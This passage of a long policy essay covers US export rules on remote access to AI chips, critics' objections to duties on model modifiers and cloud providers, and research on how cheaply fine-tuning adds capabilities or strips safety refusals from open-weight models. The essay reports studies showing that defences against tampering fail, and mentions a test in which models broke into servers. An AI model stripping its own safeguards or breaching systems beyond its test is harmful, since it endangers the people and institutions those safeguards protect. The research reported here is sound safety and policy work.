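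Buyers in the five countries don't need this licence if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. They are still subject to the rule on remote access, which has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

BIS makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products or a video app uses to choose the next clip. The chips must run only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, and the exporter has to report the arrangement.

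The exception seems reasonable because ranking videos isn't an obvious military threat, but the same chips can train a language model at other times. Several of the largest Chinese users of computing power run shopping or video services. A data centre would need to know what its tenant's software does to be sure that the exception applies.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS never defines "significant" for this purpose, although the bureau seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

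BIS will also monitor which countries tolerate evasion, and it threatens those countries with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system.

### Two other attempts to control renters

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled chips almost everywhere. Published in January, it tightened the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it, including the control on weights.

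The Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The November rule's threshold is less than half of that, but the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted the chips received each year by a buyer from any country except the most restricted ones. The November rule counts the computing power that covered companies can use at one time, and puts no cap on other tenants.

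According to a summary on JD Supra, the Diffusion Rule required the buyer in certain shipments to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside 18 eligible destinations, which included the United States. If the shipments added up to more than 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export. Certification was simpler for the seller than investigating every tenant, but it would do little to stop a buyer who intended to break the promise.

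In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the bureau reviews licence applications for direct sales of certain chips. The conditions include customer checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a secondary summary that is weaker evidence than the rule itself. An exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia or six other destinations. It must also verify that the recipient checks its customers, keeps the chips physically secure and limits remote access and transfers of model weights.

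These conditions give BIS the users' names before the chips leave. Under the November rule, the supplier keeps the evidence and BIS can see it only on request. The January method is therefore stronger, but BIS can use it only when someone has applied for a licence.

The licences already granted for chip sales weaken the case for the November rule. HeadTopics, citing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of these chips may be weaker than an H100 and some may never have shipped, but the total is more than a thousand times the 758 H100s that a foreign data centre may have without a licence. A defender of the rule could reply that the government approved those sales and can attach conditions to them, whereas a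 rental in Malaysia could let a Chinese company use newer chips without any official knowing. That is a good reason to require a licence, but a poor reason to refuse one when BIS would let the same company buy similar chips.

### Does BIS have the authority?

Congress gave BIS its powers over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau's earlier advice implied that these powers didn't extend to renting out computing capacity, since only data crosses a border. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

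The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the question by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if it decided that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It has since stalled in the Senate. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

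BIS had itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Anyone who challenges the rule in court is likely to cite this lobbying. The bureau would probably answer that the rule regulates hardware, as export law always has, and only considers how the buyer will use it.

This answer is strongest for new shipments, where a physical chip leaves a supplier and BIS asks what it is for. It is weaker when a chip is already in place and only the tenant changes, because BIS has to call that change a transfer. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline for existing rentals, where neither the chip nor the tenant has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for those rentals would lift.

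A court defeat on existing rentals might matter less than it seems. An operator that won the right to keep its Chinese tenant would still need American chips when its current ones became outdated, and BIS could refuse to let it have them.

### Were the rentals already unlawful?

BIS claims that its 50% test only explains what the October 2023 rule already meant. In the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, it says the older control "has never been limited only to" direct shipments to companies of concern. Companies that violated that control "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

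The claim has large consequences for a data centre that rented most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024, perhaps after its lawyers had read BIS's advice on computing services. Whoever supplied the chips for that purpose needed a licence, according to BIS. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition went unnoticed for years, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past projects significant but contestable.

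BIS's position isn't an absurd reading of the words. If someone builds a data centre to serve one Chinese company, it is natural enough to say the chips are "for" that company. The bureau could also point to the Diffusion Rule's certificate, which treated renting out access as a kind of transfer. But if the 2023 rule already covered renting, it is hard to see why the bureau didn't withdraw its contrary advice. The claim is much more convincing as an interpretation for the future than as an account of what companies should have known.

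BIS applies its reading of the 2023 rule only to companies that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or that used more than half of a data centre's compute. Under this test, a Chinese tenant that rented a tenth of a large data centre wasn't breaking the rule, however many chips that was.

### Chips that never leave the United States

The rule doesn't restrict what a Chinese company rents inside the United States. According to the National Law Review, this is because a chip that goes to an American data centre hasn't been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. An American cloud company may therefore need a licence to serve a Chinese customer from Johor, but this rule doesn't require one to serve the same customer from Ohio.

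There are some reasons to worry less about data centres in the United States than about those abroad. American authorities can inspect them, obtain their records by court order and cut off a customer. But the authorities first have to learn that the customer exists, and the 2024 proposal to make cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers has never taken effect.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help providers that want to report but fear legal trouble, though it would do nothing about those that would rather not know about misuse.

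A larger omission, for anyone worried about dangerous AI in general, is that the November rule selects tenants by nationality, so its remote-access control doesn't apply to companies without links to the covered countries, whatever they train. The rule is the most detailed duty any government has placed on chip sellers and foreign data centres in this area, but it would need a trigger other than nationality to serve as a general limit on frontier AI.

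### Reactions up to December 2026

The governments and companies most affected were cautious. Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) reports that Singapore was studying the details and that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which cites The Edge Malaysia. Malaysia has a lot to lose, because it has approved data-centre investments worth about $95 billion since 2021.

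The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This information could help suppliers check what operators tell them, if Malaysia shared it.

The US government added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist in the week after the rule took effect. Congress also pressed for stricter controls after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive angered members of both parties. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, but the House version had nothing comparable. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation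 In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring wrote that Congress might act on chip exports before the new members took their seats.

The rule's effect will depend heavily on enforcement. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who expects a considerable shift even if enforcement is only "half-hearted". Kevin Kurland, a former export enforcement official at the Commerce Department, believes the rule closes the loophole. Washington is also sending export-control officers to its embassies to look for smuggled chips. Those officers may have more work after February, because an operator in Malaysia that drops its Chinese tenants will have spare chips that buyers in China would pay well for.

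## The case against extending limits downstream

Some critics argue that nobody should carry an extra duty. They would largely keep the current rules for modifiers, cloud providers and chip sellers, and rely on ordinary law, better defences or voluntary guidance.

This view had considerable public support in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about as good as the best publicly available models from earlier that year. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the White House science adviser then said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. The Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. The think tank objects that the alleged misconduct was fraudulent access and chip smuggling,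 not the publication of weights.

On 24 July, an industry letter urged the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, by Microsoft's count. Masnick writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Nvidia organised the letter, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic had not signed. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome, since it can sell more chips if more companies run their own models.

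### Punishing harmful uses

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have long regulated how people use a technology rather than how it is built. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI. Perault would spend public money on training prosecutors to handle such cases. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on them.

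Open-source developers make a more technical version of the argument. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a powerful model is like a general-purpose computer, which nobody can build to be useful for everything except crime. He later proposed regulating AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure (quoted in Willison 2024). On this view, Cursor could train Kimi K2.5 however it liked, but a hospital that used the result to choose treatments would have to meet medical standards.

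AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the same comparison with computers. It argues that whether a request is harmful depends largely on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers may come from the bank or from a thief, and retraining the model won't reveal which.

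Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is a mistake. That seems right, because a model can't recognise every phishing email but can refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. Someone who modifies the model can remove that refusal. The hammer comparison also leaves out products whose manufacture governments do regulate, such as medicines and aircraft. Williams and colleagues include the certification of aircraft modifications among their comparisons.

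### What a modifier could be liable for

If lawmakers add no duties, someone harmed by a modified model can still sue. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to help network engineers and publishes the result. The training weakens the model's refusals, but the company never checks for this. A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the company for negligence.

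The hospital would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage by that failure. It has a decent argument on the first two points. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier's risks may be easier to foresee than the original developer's, because the modifier often works in one field. A company that trains a model on network security should probably expect some people to use it to break into networks.

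Causation is much harder to prove. The hospital would need evidence that the attacker used this model, that the original model would have refused, and that the attacker would have failed without the help. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer, the company would have no record of the conversation. Its lawyers could also argue that another free model would have given the same answers, or that the attacker's deliberate act was the real cause.

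Product liability requires a defect. Under one common American test, the claimant must show that a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. Here that design might include a final, inexpensive round of training to restore the model's refusals. The test is less helpful when honest customers pay for the same ability that makes the model dangerous. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product.

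The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, so injured patients could sue and the hospital could not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover many hobbyists who share models.

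a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* would make such claims harder. Courts would presume that the user is responsible for what a model produces on request, unless the developer was at fault, for instance by designing the product for wrongdoing. Each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault, and lawmakers would consider capping damages. The firm fears a "liability cartel", in which only large companies can afford the lawsuits and few developers dare to publish their models.

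These limits weaken the case for relying on liability. Suppose an attack causes $100 million of damage, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the modifier and 10% to the original developer. If the criminal has no money and the modifier has $2 million, the victims recover only $12 million, which is unfair to them. If the court could make any defendant pay the others' shares, the victims might recover everything, but that would be unfair to the original developer, which would pay $98 million for $10 million worth of fault.

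A more serious problem is that liability comes after the harm, and a small modifier cannot pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a modification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is

$10 billion / 10,000 = $1 million.

A modifier with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only

$2 million / 10,000 = $200.

A $50,000 test that removed the risk would benefit society, but a modifier that cared only about its own money would not pay for it. Compulsory insurance could help, but it would be another duty imposed before any harm occurred. Liability is therefore a poor way to deal with the risk of a pandemic, though it is a reasonable answer to fraud or a botched medical product.

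### Only the added risk should count

A second group of critics accepts that a modified model can be dangerous but asks how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This added risk is called marginal risk. If a criminal can use a search engine to find the same instructions the model would give, a rule on people who modify models prevents very little.

Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for measuring this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. For a company that wants to publish a model fine-tuned to find software flaws, they might look like this:

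1. Specify the threat, such as unskilled criminals attacking hospitals that run old software.
2. Establish what those criminals can already do without open models.
3. Establish how well hospitals can already defend themselves.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk, for example by comparing attackers who have the new model with attackers who have only existing tools.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Hospitals might use the same model to find the flaws first.
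6. State the remaining uncertainty and the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two risks. They found that open models added little risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use AI too, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, for which good defences seemed hard to find. The framework can therefore support a rule on modifiers. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which Williams and colleagues mention, contains an offence aimed at models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

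The first result, from early 2024, may well be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had combined several previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Those models were closed, so the incident doesn't measure the risk from open ones, but it suggests that the earlier comparison needs repeating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and that later fine-tuning can change the results.

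Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to government restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so restrictions gain only that much time. They would put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding flaws in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. These defences work whether the attacker used an original model, a modified one or no AI model at all.

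Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best. But they concede that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, and that the American government has been slow to invest in resilience. A few months may be valuable to a hospital that is still repairing its systems.

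Critics of marginal risk ask what a new model should be compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If they compare it with available models, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to a frog not noticing that its water is coming to the boil.

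An example in *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, helps to show the problem. It imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, the chance is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%.

If ten such laboratories operate independently, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic rises to 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. With nine, it would be about 66%. The tenth laboratory, though as careless as the first, can therefore claim to add only four percentage points.

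Modifiers could also excuse themselves by arguing that their own release makes little difference. Once someone has published a version of a model without refusals, the next person to do so adds almost nothing, and even the first can say that somebody else would have done it within a week. Some original developers already reason this way. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that several companies' safety frameworks allow weaker precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

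A fixed baseline would solve much of this. Regulators could compare every modified model with the tools available in, say, 2023, and limit the total increase in risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about open weights, calling it a "slippery slope" to compare each release only with the last. Even with a fixed baseline, comparing risks isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness.

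### What cloud customers would have to reveal

The privacy objection applies mainly to proposals that make cloud providers monitor their customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes what the US government might have learned under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Reports on a large training run would have included the customer's identity, the run's expected computing power, its start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches.

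Much of this is commercially sensitive. A rival that knew the size and date of a company's next training run could guess when the resulting model would appear and how good it might be. A record of past breaches would interest hackers too. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo, however, suspect that the French AI company Mistral influenced the criticism.

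Civil-liberties advocates compare a duty to inspect the work of customers who rent computing power to earlier American limits on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed backdoors so that it could always read private messages. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The advocates argue that a duty to inspect would similarly weaken everyone's confidentiality to catch a few criminals.

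Extending limits downstream might not catch customers who break them. Allison and Triolo expect that providers would have to rely on customers for information about safety tests and breaches. Customers could lie, and those who answered honestly would give up their secrets.

Supporters of customer checks can reply that a provider doesn't need to read anyone's data to verify a company's name, owners and total use, and already has most of this information for billing. According to the National Law Review, the records that BIS expects under its November 2026 rule also mainly concern who owns a data centre's customers. The objection is therefore weak against identity checks for very large customers, but much stronger against a duty to find out what a customer is training, which providers may be technically unable to do.

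As a compromise, Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. The cloud provider would only confirm that its customer had reported. This would keep a French company's plans out of American files, but it requires governments to trust each other and be willing to build such a system.

### Small firms and their gatekeepers

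The last objection is that extra duties favour large companies. Many compliance costs are fixed, because a company needs roughly the same lawyers and tests whether it has ten customers or ten million. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, it takes a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $2 million, but 0.0005% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 billion. Perault expects consumers to have fewer products to choose from if only a few large companies can afford to build models.

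Duties on intermediaries could also require companies to vet their own competitors. According to Allison and Triolo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. All three also develop AI models. A start-up would have good reason to worry if it had to explain its plans to one of them before renting chips.

Original developers can act as gatekeepers even without new legal limits. Meta lets people download and fine-tune its open-weight model Muse Spark Open, but a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate licence to sell access to the model or its outputs through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* (2026). If the law made Meta responsible for what modifiers do, the company could refuse these licences and cite safety. The Cato Institute's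 *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) argues that this kind of government favouritism towards closed models is currently a greater danger than open models themselves.

A high threshold could address the complaint about cost, as the EU's one-third rule does by exempting almost every modifier. Issuing licences through a public authority would limit the gatekeepers' power. Relying on liability instead wouldn't avoid the problem of cost. a16z itself says that start-ups are the least able to bear the cost of lawsuits, so it wants courts to dismiss weak claims early.

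However, small companies are not always low-risk. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* favors thresholds based on market presence over thresholds based on compute or training costs, which companies could evade by outsourcing their training. Market-based thresholds would protect start-ups well, but they would also exempt a five-person firm that gives away a dangerous model and earns nothing from it.

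### Proposals the critics could live with

Voluntary guidance has the best chance of wide support, and Williams and colleagues recommend it as a minimum. Under such guidance, modifiers would choose models whose developers provide documentation and a way to report incidents, update the documentation after making changes, and assess any modification they suspect has raised the risk. A small modifier could cite the guidance when asking a large developer for information. Courts might also consult it in negligence cases when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, so ignoring it could be costly. The guidance would have no effect on people who intend harm.

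Very high thresholds would satisfy only some of the critics. Williams and colleagues suggest that a compute criterion for modifiers might start at 10% of the threshold for original developers, a level they regard as very high. With the EU's threshold, that is 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's one-third rule is more lenient. For the model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier examples, it sets a threshold twenty times higher. Such thresholds should reassure people whose main concern is cost, but not those who object to regulating models at all. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* (2024), Midha rejected even that California bill's high threshold because the law would still have regulated models instead of their misuse.

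Kapoor and Narayanan judge government action by three criteria: whether it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, whether it burdens those not directly responsible, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. They support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild. They even call chip export controls "a modest intervention", though they don't think them very effective. By their criteria, a law requiring modifiers to report serious incidents should be acceptable, but one requiring a licence for every open-weight release would not be.

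The two sides could also agree on some of the industry's own proposals. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. The International Center for Law & Economics wants policymakers to recognise that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. It doesn't propose a legal duty, but its reasoning would support one for companies that host modified models, since they can see suspicious requests and close accounts without inspecting how anyone trained the model.

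## How much a small modification can change a model

Some critics could accept a very high compute threshold. Such a threshold is enough to keep people safe if small modifications hardly matter, but it misses most of the risk if they can make a harmless model dangerous.

Someone who modifies a model can raise the risk in two ways, by adding abilities or by removing safeguards. Researchers have tested both, and the results are quite different.

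### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its original training. A developer can teach the model to use tools, write better instructions for it, build software around it, pick the best of several answers, or fine-tune it on better data. The benefits are hard to compare, since ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. The review therefore converts each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same result.

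Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*. If a model without the technique would need *C*′ to perform equally well on the same task, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped as much as increasing the training compute more than 20-fold, but it used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. If the original training had cost $1 million, spending another $1,000 on fine-tuning would have matched the results of a model that cost more than $20 million to train.

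Davidson and colleagues give these estimates for some of the other techniques:

| Technique | Gain on the tests used | Fine-tuning, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Teaching it to browse the web (WebGPT) | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
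| Using a fine-tuned checker to choose among 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the review improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

By these figures, the EU's one-third rule looks far too lenient. The smaller model in the earlier examples took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a modifier uses 1% of that compute and achieves a gain of 5. On the chosen task, its model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Yet if the original compute is known, a 1% fine-tune doesn't make the modifier a provider. The techniques in the table that use more compute per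 answer may not add any training compute, and a single attacker can easily pay for a few such answers.

The estimates are rough, though. Davidson and colleagues took results from other papers rather than running experiments, and they don't have high confidence in each figure. A gain also applies only to the task that researchers measured. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Giving a model a calculator makes it better at arithmetic, but doesn't improve it in general as much as twenty times the training compute would.

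Developers have also begun to use many of these techniques before releasing a model, which probably leaves modifiers with fewer easy gains than in 2023. Cursor's Composer 2 shows that a modifier can still improve a model a lot with reinforcement learning, but Cursor may have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. The one-third rule suits modifications of that size, but those that use little compute need a separate test.

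### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, who could fine-tune the model extensively but couldn't have trained it from scratch. The researchers also had OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which most people who modify models don't have.

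They compared the result with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The fine-tuning made a clear difference in biology. The model almost entirely stopped refusing, kept its general abilities, and improved on many of the biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task the researchers had specifically trained it for.

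In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

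Wallace and colleagues also tried cheaper methods. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions, a form of distillation, brought no improvement on the hacking puzzles. This small experiment doesn't rule out gains from campaigns as large as those Anthropic reported. Using more computing power when running the model had mixed results. In biology, asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. In hacking, repeated attempts did help, but the researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a hospital's live network would probably attract attention.

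OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either area.

A high compute threshold would have been fairly safe for gpt-oss, but only because of the model's own limits. The budget shows how much modification such a threshold would miss. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 chip-hours, or between 7 × 10^23 and 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the two estimates of chip speed in the earlier examples. Anyone modifying a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP or more to train could spend the full $1 million and stay under the EU's one-third line.

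OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to publish, but the researchers acknowledge what they may have missed. They had relatively little specialised training data, gave the model only simple tools, and didn't restore the biology data that OpenAI had left out of the original training. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimate those models' worst-case abilities. The larger problem is the study's age, because if poor general skills held gpt-oss back in 2025, the same fine-tuning might make an open-weight model of late 2026, such as Kimi K3, much better at hacking.

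### Refusals are cheap to remove

Removing the refusals was the easiest part of OpenAI's experiment, and researchers had known for some time that it was possible. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. A very small amount of fine-tuning, at trivial cost, made both models comply with most harmful requests.

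Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary training data could weaken refusals, though to a lesser extent. A company might fine-tune a model into a tutor for school pupils without noticing that it now answers questions the original would have declined. The researchers suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

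Developers have since proposed dozens of defences, but the evidence that they work has been poor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited. One difficulty is that developers tend to test their own defences too gently. They often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the best defences, these survive only several hundred steps.

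*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which recounts this finding, provides a common test to settle such disputes. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with built-in defences. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they searched 40 training settings for the most damaging one, as a determined attacker would. They scored the model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

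All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did no better in a smaller trial. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. For one version of Llama 3, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

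The defences mostly made no difference. One lowered a model's worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some worked against a much weaker attack. One defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers adjusted its settings. Such a defence might help against accidental damage, but somebody who wants to remove the refusals can train for longer.

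A compute threshold low enough to catch the removal of refusals would therefore cover practically everyone who fine-tunes a model. Removing refusals takes so much less compute than the one-third rule's threshold that lowering the threshold to a tenth, or even a hundredth, still wouldn't catch it.

### Knowledge that a model never acquired

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a modifier only has to remove the refusals. If the developer removes the dangerous material from the training data before pre-training, a modifier who wants the model to have that knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

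O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much harder this is. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the stricter version, it discarded every document containing at least two of them, 8–9% of the total. In the other version, during the last stage of training, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as the training.

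The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, which the researchers measured with relatively harmless questions about virology and related subjects. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of material they had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still hadn't caught up with the unfiltered model. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other defences.

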